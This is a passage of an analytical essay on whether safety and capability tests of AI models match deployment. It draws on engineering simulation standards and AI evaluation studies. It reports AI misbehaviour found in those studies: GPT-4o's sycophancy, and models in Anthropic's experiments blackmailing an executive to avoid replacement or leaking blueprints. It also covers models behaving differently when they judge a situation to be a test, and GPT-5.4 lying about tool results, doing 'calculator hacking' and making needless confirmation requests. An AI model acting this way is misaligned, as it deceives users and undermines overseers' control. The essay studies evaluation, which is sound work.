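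Robustness concerns how much the results change when conditions change slightly. To measure it, the company would vary conditions such as session length, the wording of an instruction or the agent's permissions, and see how the deletion rate changes. Combinations matter because an agent that is safe with a live database and safe in a long session might be unsafe when the two are combined. As a guideline, NASA takes "few" variables to mean under 20%, "many" to mean 20% to 50%, and "most" to mean more than half. These percentages make sense for a spacecraft simulation, whose parameters engineers can list. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an instruction to an AI model can vary, so a developer could raise its percentage just by listing fewer of them.

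### What the results may support

Validation also determines where engineers may rely on a simulation. NASA defines the domain of validation as the region enclosing the conditions at which simulation and measurement agree, and each output can have its own domain. A sandbox might accurately predict how often the agent finishes a task across a wide range of projects, but accurately predict how often it damages files only in small ones.

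The domain will be too narrow if engineers validate only under easy conditions. NASA's handbook lists emergencies, unintended inputs, human errors and maintenance among the conditions to include, along with the transitions between them. For a coding agent, one such transition is a customer replacing a practice database with the live one mid-session. The handbook also explains why small samples tend to underestimate variability. For example, someone who times a drive on a few sunny days will miss the effect of rain.

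At the end of development, engineers must record the simulation's permissible uses, based on its intended use, its assumptions and the domains in which it was verified and validated. In an AI test, these would limit what the company may infer from the sandbox, not how customers may use the agent. For example, sandbox results from one-hour tasks might be permissible evidence about one-hour tasks in deployment, but not about an agent that runs for a week.

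NASA lets engineers exceed these limits, but they must attach a warning to the results with the limit, how far they exceeded it and an assessment of the effect. The company could therefore still cite its one-hour tasks in support of an agent that works for a week, but whoever approved the release would see the warning beside the result. Engineers must also warn decision makers about missed acceptance criteria and violated assumptions, and either give them an estimate of the uncertainty or state clearly that none exists.

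NASA requires engineers to record the domain of validation, but only recommends that they record which aspects of the simulation they did not validate. A report could therefore comply by stating that the sandbox matched deployment for small projects, without mentioning that databases had not been validated.

According to the handbook, engineers may extend a domain of validation when operational data confirm a prediction made outside it. The standard requires guidance on obsolescence, meaning changes to the real system that invalidate the simulation. For a coding agent, such changes might include a new tool, new standing instructions or an update to the AI model.

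Validation can also go wrong because the real-world data are bad. NASA's handbook calls the danger of rejecting a valid simulation "model builder's risk" and the danger of accepting an invalid one "model user's risk". It describes the second as potentially more dangerous, because faulty measurements can agree with a faulty simulation, and then nobody has a reason to look further. Suppose the sandbox's grader misses any deletion that the agent repairs before the task ends, and the company's deployment records contain only deletions customers complained about. Both could show a deletion rate of zero, and the apparent agreement would encourage the company to trust its next clean result, even if that result is wrong.

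### How far the NASA rules cover AI

The handbook's section on AI is mainly for engineers who use AI to predict the behaviour of something else. A typical case is a neural network that learns from the results of a slow physics simulation and then approximates them quickly. NASA says engineers can often assess such a network much as they would any statistical model, by examining its training data and testing it on independent data. The standard applies less to AI that does not predict a real system's response. The handbook's examples of such AI include generative chatbots, image generators and note-taking tools that support engineers' work, and it describes generative AI tools as outside its scope.

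Applying the standard to the release of a chatbot or coding agent is therefore an analogy, but a reasonable one, because the sandbox imitates deployment conditions and people rely on it for a decision with serious consequences. However, the levels suit systems whose operating range engineers can describe with quantities such as temperature and load, whereas an agent's operating range includes anything a customer might type.

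The handbook may apply more directly to the simulated customer in the test. Although it is also a chatbot, the simulated customer is an AI model that predicts how a real customer would respond, which is the kind of role the handbook covers. The handbook advises that training data should include abnormal circumstances as well as normal ones, and should not be so clean that the AI can't cope with the disorder of the real world. The simulated shoppers in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, who were more polite than real people, may have had a problem of this sort. The handbook also warns that even when developers publish a model's internal parameters, they often keep its training data private, which can make the model difficult or impossible to evaluate.

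### Medical devices and automated vehicles

Other fields also tie the amount of validation to risk. ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for simulations of medical devices, adapts several ideas from NASA's. *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (2026) applies it, together with guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to a simulation of patients' breathing on a ventilator. As the paper summarises them, the ASME standard makes the rigour of verification, validation and uncertainty analysis proportionate to the risk of relying on the simulation, and the FDA guidance organises the evidence into categories. The researchers first define the context of use. Their checks then move from the computer code to bench tests, living subjects and whole populations, in a fixed order meant to stop anyone from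 picking whichever validation is convenient.

Engineers assess the credibility of virtual tests for automated vehicles scenario by scenario. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) explains that these methods rely on simulators with engineered parts, such as a sensor model, that engineers can check against physics or recorded data. Engineers can then measure, bound and report the gap between simulated and real results. International standards also require developers to state the conditions in which an automated vehicle is supposed to work, and to treat anything outside them as a source of risk.

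### When the simulator is itself an AI model

These methods are harder to apply when nobody has engineered the simulator's parts, as with a world model, an AI model that has learned from recordings how an environment responds to actions. Developers can test driving software by letting it steer inside a world model, which generates video of what would happen next, and then judging whether it drove safely. Oefinger and colleagues observe that this inverts the usual order of trust, because the simulator used to judge the software is itself an unverified product of training.

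World models make this worse because they learn from recordings that mostly show the choices of human drivers, who rarely steer into oncoming traffic. If the software under test does so, the world model must extrapolate from very little data, just when its predictions matter most. A simulated customer has the same weakness, because its training data probably includes many ordinary requests for help but few conversations with an agent that has just deleted the customer's files.

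Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of five levels for such simulators. A simulator must satisfy each level before it can claim the next.

- L0, generation quality, requires the simulated world to look realistic and stay coherent over time. It supports no conclusion about the software under test.
- L1, action-robust, requires different actions to have correspondingly different results, though not necessarily the correct ones.
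- L2, envelope-declared, requires developers to state the conditions and the length of time for which the simulator's reactions are valid. The simulator must also detect and refuse inputs from outside those conditions.
- L3, failure-attributable, requires a way to tell whether the simulator or the software under test caused a failure at or beyond the boundary.
- L4, verdict-transfer-validated, requires a measured correlation between results in the simulator and results in reality, within the stated conditions.

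The same levels could apply to a simulated customer. At L0, it would write like a real customer. At L1, it would also react differently to an agent that asks before deleting a file and to one that deletes it without asking. It would also matter whether a failure came from the agent or the simulated customer. In Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, the agents' success rates depended on the choice of simulated user, so the simulated user may have caused some of the agents' apparent failures.

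### A better picture and worse steering

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving simulators, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 driving clips, divided equally among eight manoeuvres such as turning and stopping. For each clip, they commanded a manoeuvre, had the simulator generate video of it, and used an existing program to work out from the video what the simulated car had done.

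Vista produced more realistic video, but Epona followed commands more accurately. Vista scored 151.3 against Epona's 159.4 on the standard measure of distance from real footage, and 51.6 against 86.1 on a measure more sensitive to motion (lower is better on both). Epona's car performed the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% for random guessing. Its average distance from the commanded path was 2.35 metres, compared with 4.56 for Vista, and it kept its average error within half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista. A developer who chose the simulator with the more realistic video would therefore have picked the one that responded less accurately to the software under test.

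One pair of simulators can't show how often this happens, but it does show that realism does not guarantee the right response. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge some flaws in the comparison. The program that reads the videos has an average error of 0.77 metres on real footage. The researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but took Vista's from an earlier benchmark. The two simulators also differ in design, training data and size, so the study can't explain the reversal. Epona's paths were slightly more realistic as a group on L0, so Vista was not better at everything there.

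The test for L1 is also lenient. A simulator passes if it follows commands significantly more often than chance, so Vista passed even though it performed the wrong manoeuvre two times out of three. Few developers would trust such a simulator to test their driving software, so L1 carries no claim of validity.

Most of the five-level ladder is untested. For L2, the researchers measured how long each simulator kept to the commanded path, but they did not compare its reactions with real physics or test whether it could refuse unfamiliar inputs. They did not test L3 or L4, which need records of real failures and outcomes. They also leave open whether the five levels together are sufficient and whether they are in the right order.

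Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt the order. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, they survey the same field and propose their own ladder, from L0 to L7. They regard their levels as a hierarchy of evidence that spans several independent dimensions, and they point out that a world model can be useful for planning without producing realistic images. If so, realism is not a necessary first step for world models in general, though Oefinger and colleagues confine their ladder to those that generate video. Yu and colleagues also find that papers on world models sometimes claim more than their tests can establish, for example by offering video quality as evidence that a model is good for making decisions. They argue that a simulator's fidelity has to be judged relative to a declared use, much as Zeigler ties validity to an experimental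 frame.

L4 has its own gap, because deciding whether to release an agent takes accurate rates as well as an accurate ranking. Suppose three coding agents damage files in 2%, 4% and 6% of real tasks, and a sandbox shows rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. The correlation is perfect, and the sandbox correctly identifies the safest agent. But a company that releases any agent with a sandbox rate below 2.5% would approve the second one, whose real rate is 4%.

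### How the standards compare with Zeigler's grades

None of these schemes corresponds exactly to one of Zeigler's grades. The table gives the nearest match when the stakes are high.

| Scheme | What it demands for a high-stakes decision | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's standard | Full compliance, with thresholds that the programme sets. At the top validation level, all outputs match real measurements over the whole operating range | Replicative, and predictive if the agreement also holds between the measured points |
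| ASME V&V 40 with FDA guidance | More rigorous verification, validation and uncertainty analysis as the risk rises | Replicative, with some attention to structure through checks of plausibility |
| Credibility assessment for automated driving | A measured and bounded gap between simulated and real results, for stated scenarios | Replicative |
| Oefinger and colleagues' ladder | Correlation with real outcomes inside the stated conditions, and a way to attribute failures outside them | Predictive, but only for the verdict and only as a correlation |

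No row in the table requires structural validity. NASA comes closest by requiring a check that the simulation's design suits the problem, but it places this check at level 1, as a condition for all higher levels, while Zeigler ranks structural validity highest. This is partly because NASA's check is less strict. Its engineers review whether a design is adequate and don't have to match it to the real system state by state. For example, the solar-array simulation reached level 4 with simplified shapes.

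NASA can do this because its engineers usually understand the physics of what they simulate. As with the resistor, that knowledge lets them trust a simulation between the conditions they have measured. The company has no comparable knowledge of its coding agent. If it has tested the agent on scratch databases with ten tables and with a thousand, it can reasonably expect similar behaviour on one with a hundred. But a live database does not lie between two scratch ones, and whether the agent treats it differently depends on how the agent works internally.

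## Do AI tests reproduce behaviour already seen in deployment?

Replicative validity should be the easiest of Zeigler's grades to check, because it only requires agreement with behaviour already observed. Checking it for an AI test requires two sets of results on the same property of the same AI model, one from the test and one from deployment. Outsiders rarely see both, because deployment records are mostly private conversations. They have a few well-documented cases, and some experiments in which researchers changed one part of a test and measured how much the results changed.

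### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, an AI model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it tried to please users even when this did them no good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. Early use had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

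The update had gone through several checks before launch. Offline evaluations, which run an AI model on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, but also high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. Experts talked to the new version. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users received it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one in real use. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

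The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The trial users seemed to like the update, but some of the experts said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched it. None of the required checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

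The A/B test had real people using the real product for their own purposes, so a more realistic setting would not have helped. The fault lay in the experimental frame, because the company did not record the output that went wrong. The ratings may also have been misleading. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable answers. If training pushes an AI model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, counting thumbs-ups is a poor way to check whether the training has pushed it too far.

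The company took good results on its behaviour tests as a sign that the update behaved well in general, but it didn't. This was a false clearance of the update's general behaviour, not of sycophancy specifically, because the update never passed a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the update was, so outsiders cannot tell how large the disagreement was. The company promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. These changes should catch a repeat of April 2025, but they might not catch another trait that nobody has thought to measure.

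### Blackmail at a fictional company

Tests can also produce alarming results when nobody has seen the behaviour in real use. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 AI models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that reads a fictional company's emails and can send its own without approval. In one version, Alex is told to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is moving away from that goal, that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex the same day with an agent with opposite goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers recorded whether each model used the affair to stop the replacement.

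In a second scenario, the agent works for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a rival company asks for confidential blueprints. The researchers ran versions with a threat of replacement, with a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, with both, and with neither. The table shows how often seven of the AI models misbehaved in 100 runs each.

| AI model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking blueprints, with goal conflict only |
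|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no AI model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick was responsible for the only leak. Even when the researchers explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate was 37%, down from 96%.

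At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in deployments of its own or other companies' AI models. This is weak evidence that it had not happened, because most people in 2025 still used AI through chat, so few models had the email access that the scenario requires. A company also would not necessarily hear about misconduct by someone else's agent.

Anthropic concedes much of the criticism that its scenarios were contrived. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of its own AI models more likely to misbehave. They ruled out ethical alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. They also mentioned the affair and the replacement close together, which they acknowledge may have led AI models to use the affair simply because it was there. They call a further variant, in which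 Alex can leave Kyle to die in a server room by cancelling an emergency alert, "extremely contrived".

They reply that the experiments show what is possible. They expected such scenarios to be rare and found no sign that AI models blackmail people spontaneously. They claim that current training doesn't reliably rule the behaviour out, and a tuned prompt is a fair test of that claim even if it took many attempts to find.

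But the reply does not justify reading 96% as a forecast. Nobody can convert a rate measured on prompts written to provoke harm into a deployment rate without knowing how often such situations arise. Blackmail rates also change sharply with the scenario. Removing the goal conflict cut GPT-4.1's rate from 80% to about zero. It is also unclear whether a contrived test exaggerates the danger. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to judge first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

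So the experiments don't really contradict the deployment record. Ordinary email work probably resembles the version with no threat and no conflict, where neither the tests nor the known record shows any blackmail. Anthropic had no referent data for the other versions.

### Replacing the simulated customer with a person

These two cases do not show how much each part of a test setup contributes to a mismatch. Several researchers have studied one part, the simulated user, by replacing it with a person and keeping everything else the same.

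*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in the role of customer on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. An AI model normally plays the customer, and the agent under test has to follow the company's policies and update its database. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer on 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 AI models as the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose AI models, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

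The simulated customers seem to have made the job easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at the outset, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its turns were short messages and 49% used polite wording, compared with 29% and 15% for people. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary terseness or politeness in isolation, so they found only an association.

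By contrast, the agent did worse with four AI models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions. They also rewrote one simulated customer's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some features became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on 50 tasks.

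A close match on average can hide large errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the study of retail tasks in four countries mentioned earlier, used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to those it had always completed. Each level had three tasks, so the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45%, but the gap averaged 15 points across the six levels. With the US participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39% of the time on those it had completed in 60% of simulated runs.

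Some of that gap would appear even with a perfect simulated customer. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks through bad luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

The gap also varied with the users' dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap from the simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that validated its simulated customer on one group of users could therefore badly misjudge how the agent performs with another.

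The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually at fault for misunderstanding the task or completing only part of it. A developer who relied on the failures with simulated customers would spend time on the agent's own mistakes and could miss its trouble with confused customers.

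Simulated customers made mistakes too, and these alone caused 40% of the failures in their conversations. Their mistakes can also go unnoticed when the agent still passes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. In nearly a quarter of the agents' successful runs, the simulated user broke its own instructions, which is a failure of verification even if its behaviour was realistic.

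The human participants were only playing customers and had no money or holiday at stake. Simulated customers may therefore differ from real ones more than these studies suggest.

### What the grader counts

τ-bench's automatic grader compares the final state of the database with the expected one. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded, and the answers often differed from the grader's result. People judged 70.6% of the failed conversations to be successes, and 33% of the passed ones to be failures or only partial successes. People can be mistaken about this, since a customer can't see whether the agent has changed the wrong order. But a company that wants satisfied customers and a company that wants correct records would need different graders.

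Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much the form of a question matters, along with the scaffold, the software around an AI model that controls what text reaches it and what happens to its replies. The main study put six AI models through four safety benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and appropriate refusal, and produced 60,112 scored answers. Each AI model answered directly and inside three scaffolds:

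- ReAct, in which the AI model reasons in steps and can use simple tools;
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the AI model criticises the first one's answer;
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate "worker" call, and combines the replies.

Direct questioning gave 75.9% safe answers. ReAct gave 75.1% and the multi-agent scaffold 75.0%, both within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. Map-reduce gave 68.6%.

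Much of the apparent loss of safety came from a change in the questions. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the options before they reached the workers. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the original questions contained recognisable options, but at most five of the prompts at any worker position did. The workers answered an open question, and a final call then had to turn their replies into a choice. When Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions, four of the five AI models tested recovered 40% to 91% of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none of it.

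A smaller experiment compared the two forms directly by having five AI models answer 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended versions, for 4,400 answers in all. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7% in the multiple-choice version to 53.3% in the open-ended one. Scores for avoiding bias also rose, from 94.3% to 99.2%, as did those for truthfulness, from 79.3% to 85.0%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect both the question format and the scoring method.

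The form of the question could change which AI model looked safer. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic when questions came with lettered options (57% against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6), and Opus was the least sycophantic without them (75% against 60%). Chatbot users seldom offer lettered options, so the open version is presumably closer to deployment, but Gringras had no deployment records to check this against. The experiment does show that two versions of a test can't both match the same deployment if their results differ by 20 points.

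The exact sizes may be unreliable because Gringras tested only one implementation of each scaffold and used Opus both as the main tool for building the study and as one of the models tested. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Once, or every time

Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, contains 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 AI models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when the researchers required success across repeated tries and across the variants.

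Small error rates compound over repeated tasks. An AI model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and a hundred in a row right only about 5% of the time. An accurate single-try score may therefore still mislead a business that needs every invoice read correctly.

Kelly and colleagues built each family of prompts from a question that at least one of five AI models had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers in the final test came from visual perception. The prompts are therefore not a representative sample of easy questions, and the result can't be used to estimate how often AI models fail at simple things in ordinary use.

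### Why past agreement is weak evidence for a new AI model

On this evidence, test results most often fail to match deployment because of the choice of what to measure, and next most often because of the simulated user. OpenAI had real users but didn't measure the trait that mattered, and τ-bench's grader and its human customers disagreed about the same conversations. Scaffolds mattered less on average, except where one changed the question. This ranking may partly reflect which parts are easy to swap, such as graders, prompts and simulated customers. None of these experiments connected an agent to a live database or let it work for a month, and those differences could matter more.

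A test that matches the deployment record for one AI model may not match it for the next, because the next model is a new component and may react differently to the parts of the test that are still unrealistic. In the study by Gringras, Llama 4 gave 67.0% safe answers when questioned directly and 0.9 points more under map-reduce. A developer who had checked only Llama 4 would conclude that direct questioning is a good stand-in for a map-reduce product, but DeepSeek V3.2 dropped 15.1 points under map-reduce from a similar 70.2%. Even for Llama 4 the agreement was partly luck, because a gain of 18.8 points on sycophancy offset losses elsewhere. Opus lost 16.8 points on the same sycophancy questions.

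Successive versions from one developer are probably more alike than Llama and DeepSeek are, which is the best argument for using an earlier version's record as referent data. But OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o several times when a change in training was enough to make a new version behave differently. Developers change the training in most updates, so the similarity between versions is least reliable in the cases where they would most like to use it.

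Developers also revise their tests after a failure, which makes it easier for the tests to match past behaviour and makes a match less informative. For example, a sycophancy test added because of the April 2025 update will flag that update. Troitzsch's school simulation had the same weakness, since someone could choose the value of κ after seeing how the schools had changed. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulated user and a different set to check it. The equivalent for a new AI model is to record the expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with the rates observed afterwards, as Williams and colleagues set out to do at OpenAI.

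## Can AI tests forecast behaviour before release?

Predictive validity requires a simulation to give the right output for cases nobody has observed yet. Williams and colleagues tried to meet that standard with an AI test. They forecast how often GPT-5.4, a new ChatGPT model, would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then counted how often it did. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the AI model now in service. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and delete the rest.
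2. Have the new AI model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count. The rate in the simulation is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close the forecast came.

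### Starting from the right state

In Zeigler's scheme, a prediction is a fair test only if the simulation starts in the state that matches the real system's. A chatbot's next reply depends on its trained parameters, on chance and on the text it has received, which is mostly the conversation so far. Giving a new AI model the first eleven messages of a real conversation therefore puts it in roughly the state it would be in at that point in deployment. A test that uses single handwritten prompts starts every conversation from scratch. Testers who restarted machine B before every short run had the same problem, because they never saw it 39 inputs into its sequence.

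The match is imperfect because the old AI model wrote the earlier replies in the prefix, and the conversation might have gone differently with the new one. Web pages and other things outside the conversation may also have changed since. The method simulates only one reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new AI model's manner. In preliminary experiments, though, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

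### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as harassment, extremism, help with violent crime and encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results, claiming to be working in the background, or asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier AI model, graded the replies. For those nine categories, it also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

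The roughly 1.3 million conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its AI models. The team left out business accounts, the programming interface, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover ordinary chat.

The team compared its forecasts with two baselines. The first uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier AI models misbehave. OpenAI already reports scores on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new AI models. The team estimated deployment rates from these scores by fitting a line to the records of three earlier AI models. The second baseline assumes that every rate will stay the same as it was for the previous AI model, GPT-5.2.

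They registered three hypotheses in advance. The forecasts would beat the assumption of no change, they would beat the challenging prompts, and no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more. For the comparisons with the baselines, they scored each forecast rate p against the K misbehaving replies found among N real ones:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

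A lower score is better. A forecast scores badly if it made the observed count very improbable.

The team made its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made after the release but without knowing the outcomes.

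### Good on direction, no better than "no change" overall

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
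| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The top row shows the method's best success. Lying about tools roughly tripled between the two AI models, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. The bottom row shows its worst failure, on calculator hacking, in which the AI model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall in this behaviour, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

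Most forecasts fell between these extremes. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases that the team analysed in retrospect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 7.

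The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always common and others always rare. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing would change.

Predicting the direction of a change is a harder test, because a forecast of "no change" can't pass it. Across the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism, where every AI model scored zero, so every comparison was a tie. Without extremism, the simulation was right for nine of the remaining ten changes and the challenging prompts for seven. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither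 method did much better than chance.

The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. This average gives more weight to common categories, and it would have favoured the simulation if the team had left out one of them, fabricated facts. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for the later GPT-5.6 that the grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision.

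A test's forecast of a new AI model's behaviour should be compared with a forecast of "no change" from the old model. A developer with a model in service already knows that model's record and can use it as a forecast without further testing. Unless the test beats this forecast, the developer has learned nothing from it about the new model that the old one's record did not already show. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan similarly suggests that developers' predictions of their own test results should have to beat those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the AI model, such as its size.

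Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. It came closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't fully use this strength, because before release it has only the forecasts to indicate which rates will change. Compared with GPT-5.2's actual rates, the simulation forecast a change of that size in eight categories, and in three of them (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) the rate moved in the opposite direction. Comparing two simulations, one of each AI model, is safer because any bias they share cancels out. The team made its forecasts of direction this way.

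Chan also argues that underestimating a danger may be worse than overestimating it. Nine of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, and all nine were underestimates.

The simulation's forecasts of 6 March, the only ones that fully preceded the release, did somewhat better than the challenging prompts, but the difference could easily have been luck (p = 0.13). The April forecasts had a clear lead (p = 0.006), but it shrank (p = 0.047) when Williams and colleagues found and corrected an error in their calculation of the baseline. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they say this last figure shouldn't count as confirmation.

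The third hypothesis held because an audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but this also meant the simulation had nothing new to catch. The evidence that step 3 works is one success with a fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which an earlier release, GPT-5.1, introduced. A retrospective test showed that auditing simulated conversations would have found it before launch.

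### Where the errors came from

To trace the errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 again with prefixes from its own conversations. The AI model and the kind of conversation now match deployment, so any remaining gap must come from the simulated environment or from chance. In Zeigler's terms, this checks replicative validity. The difference between the two simulations shows how much using the old AI model's conversations added to the error.

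The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues consider this good news because engineers can fix software more easily than foresee what users will ask. Calculator hacking was plausibly affected most, since it depends on a tool.

The old conversations did less harm, but the team may have made the problem worse than necessary by drawing prefixes from a long period. It later found that misbehaviour rates vary a good deal from week to week, even with the same AI model in service. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one AI model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the AI models' standing instructions during those weeks, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, fresh prefixes are probably better than old ones, and a "no change"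 forecast depends on which weeks are used to calculate the old rate.

### Agents and their tools

The company in our example can't just replay a conversation and ask its new coding agent for the next line, because something has to answer when the agent opens a file or queries a server. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to make up the answers, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex. The simulating AI model had four aids:

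- the record of the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same response;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services.

A separate AI model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked simulations made without the aids 11.6% of the time and those made with all four 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

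This shows only realism, the lowest level in the scale that Oefinger and colleagues proposed for simulators. Better evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, where the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", as OpenAI puts it). But the team could use only sessions for which it had the complete state of the code. Sessions that depend on a live outside system, including those in which an agent could wipe a customer's database, are harder to rebuild.

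### A version for outsiders

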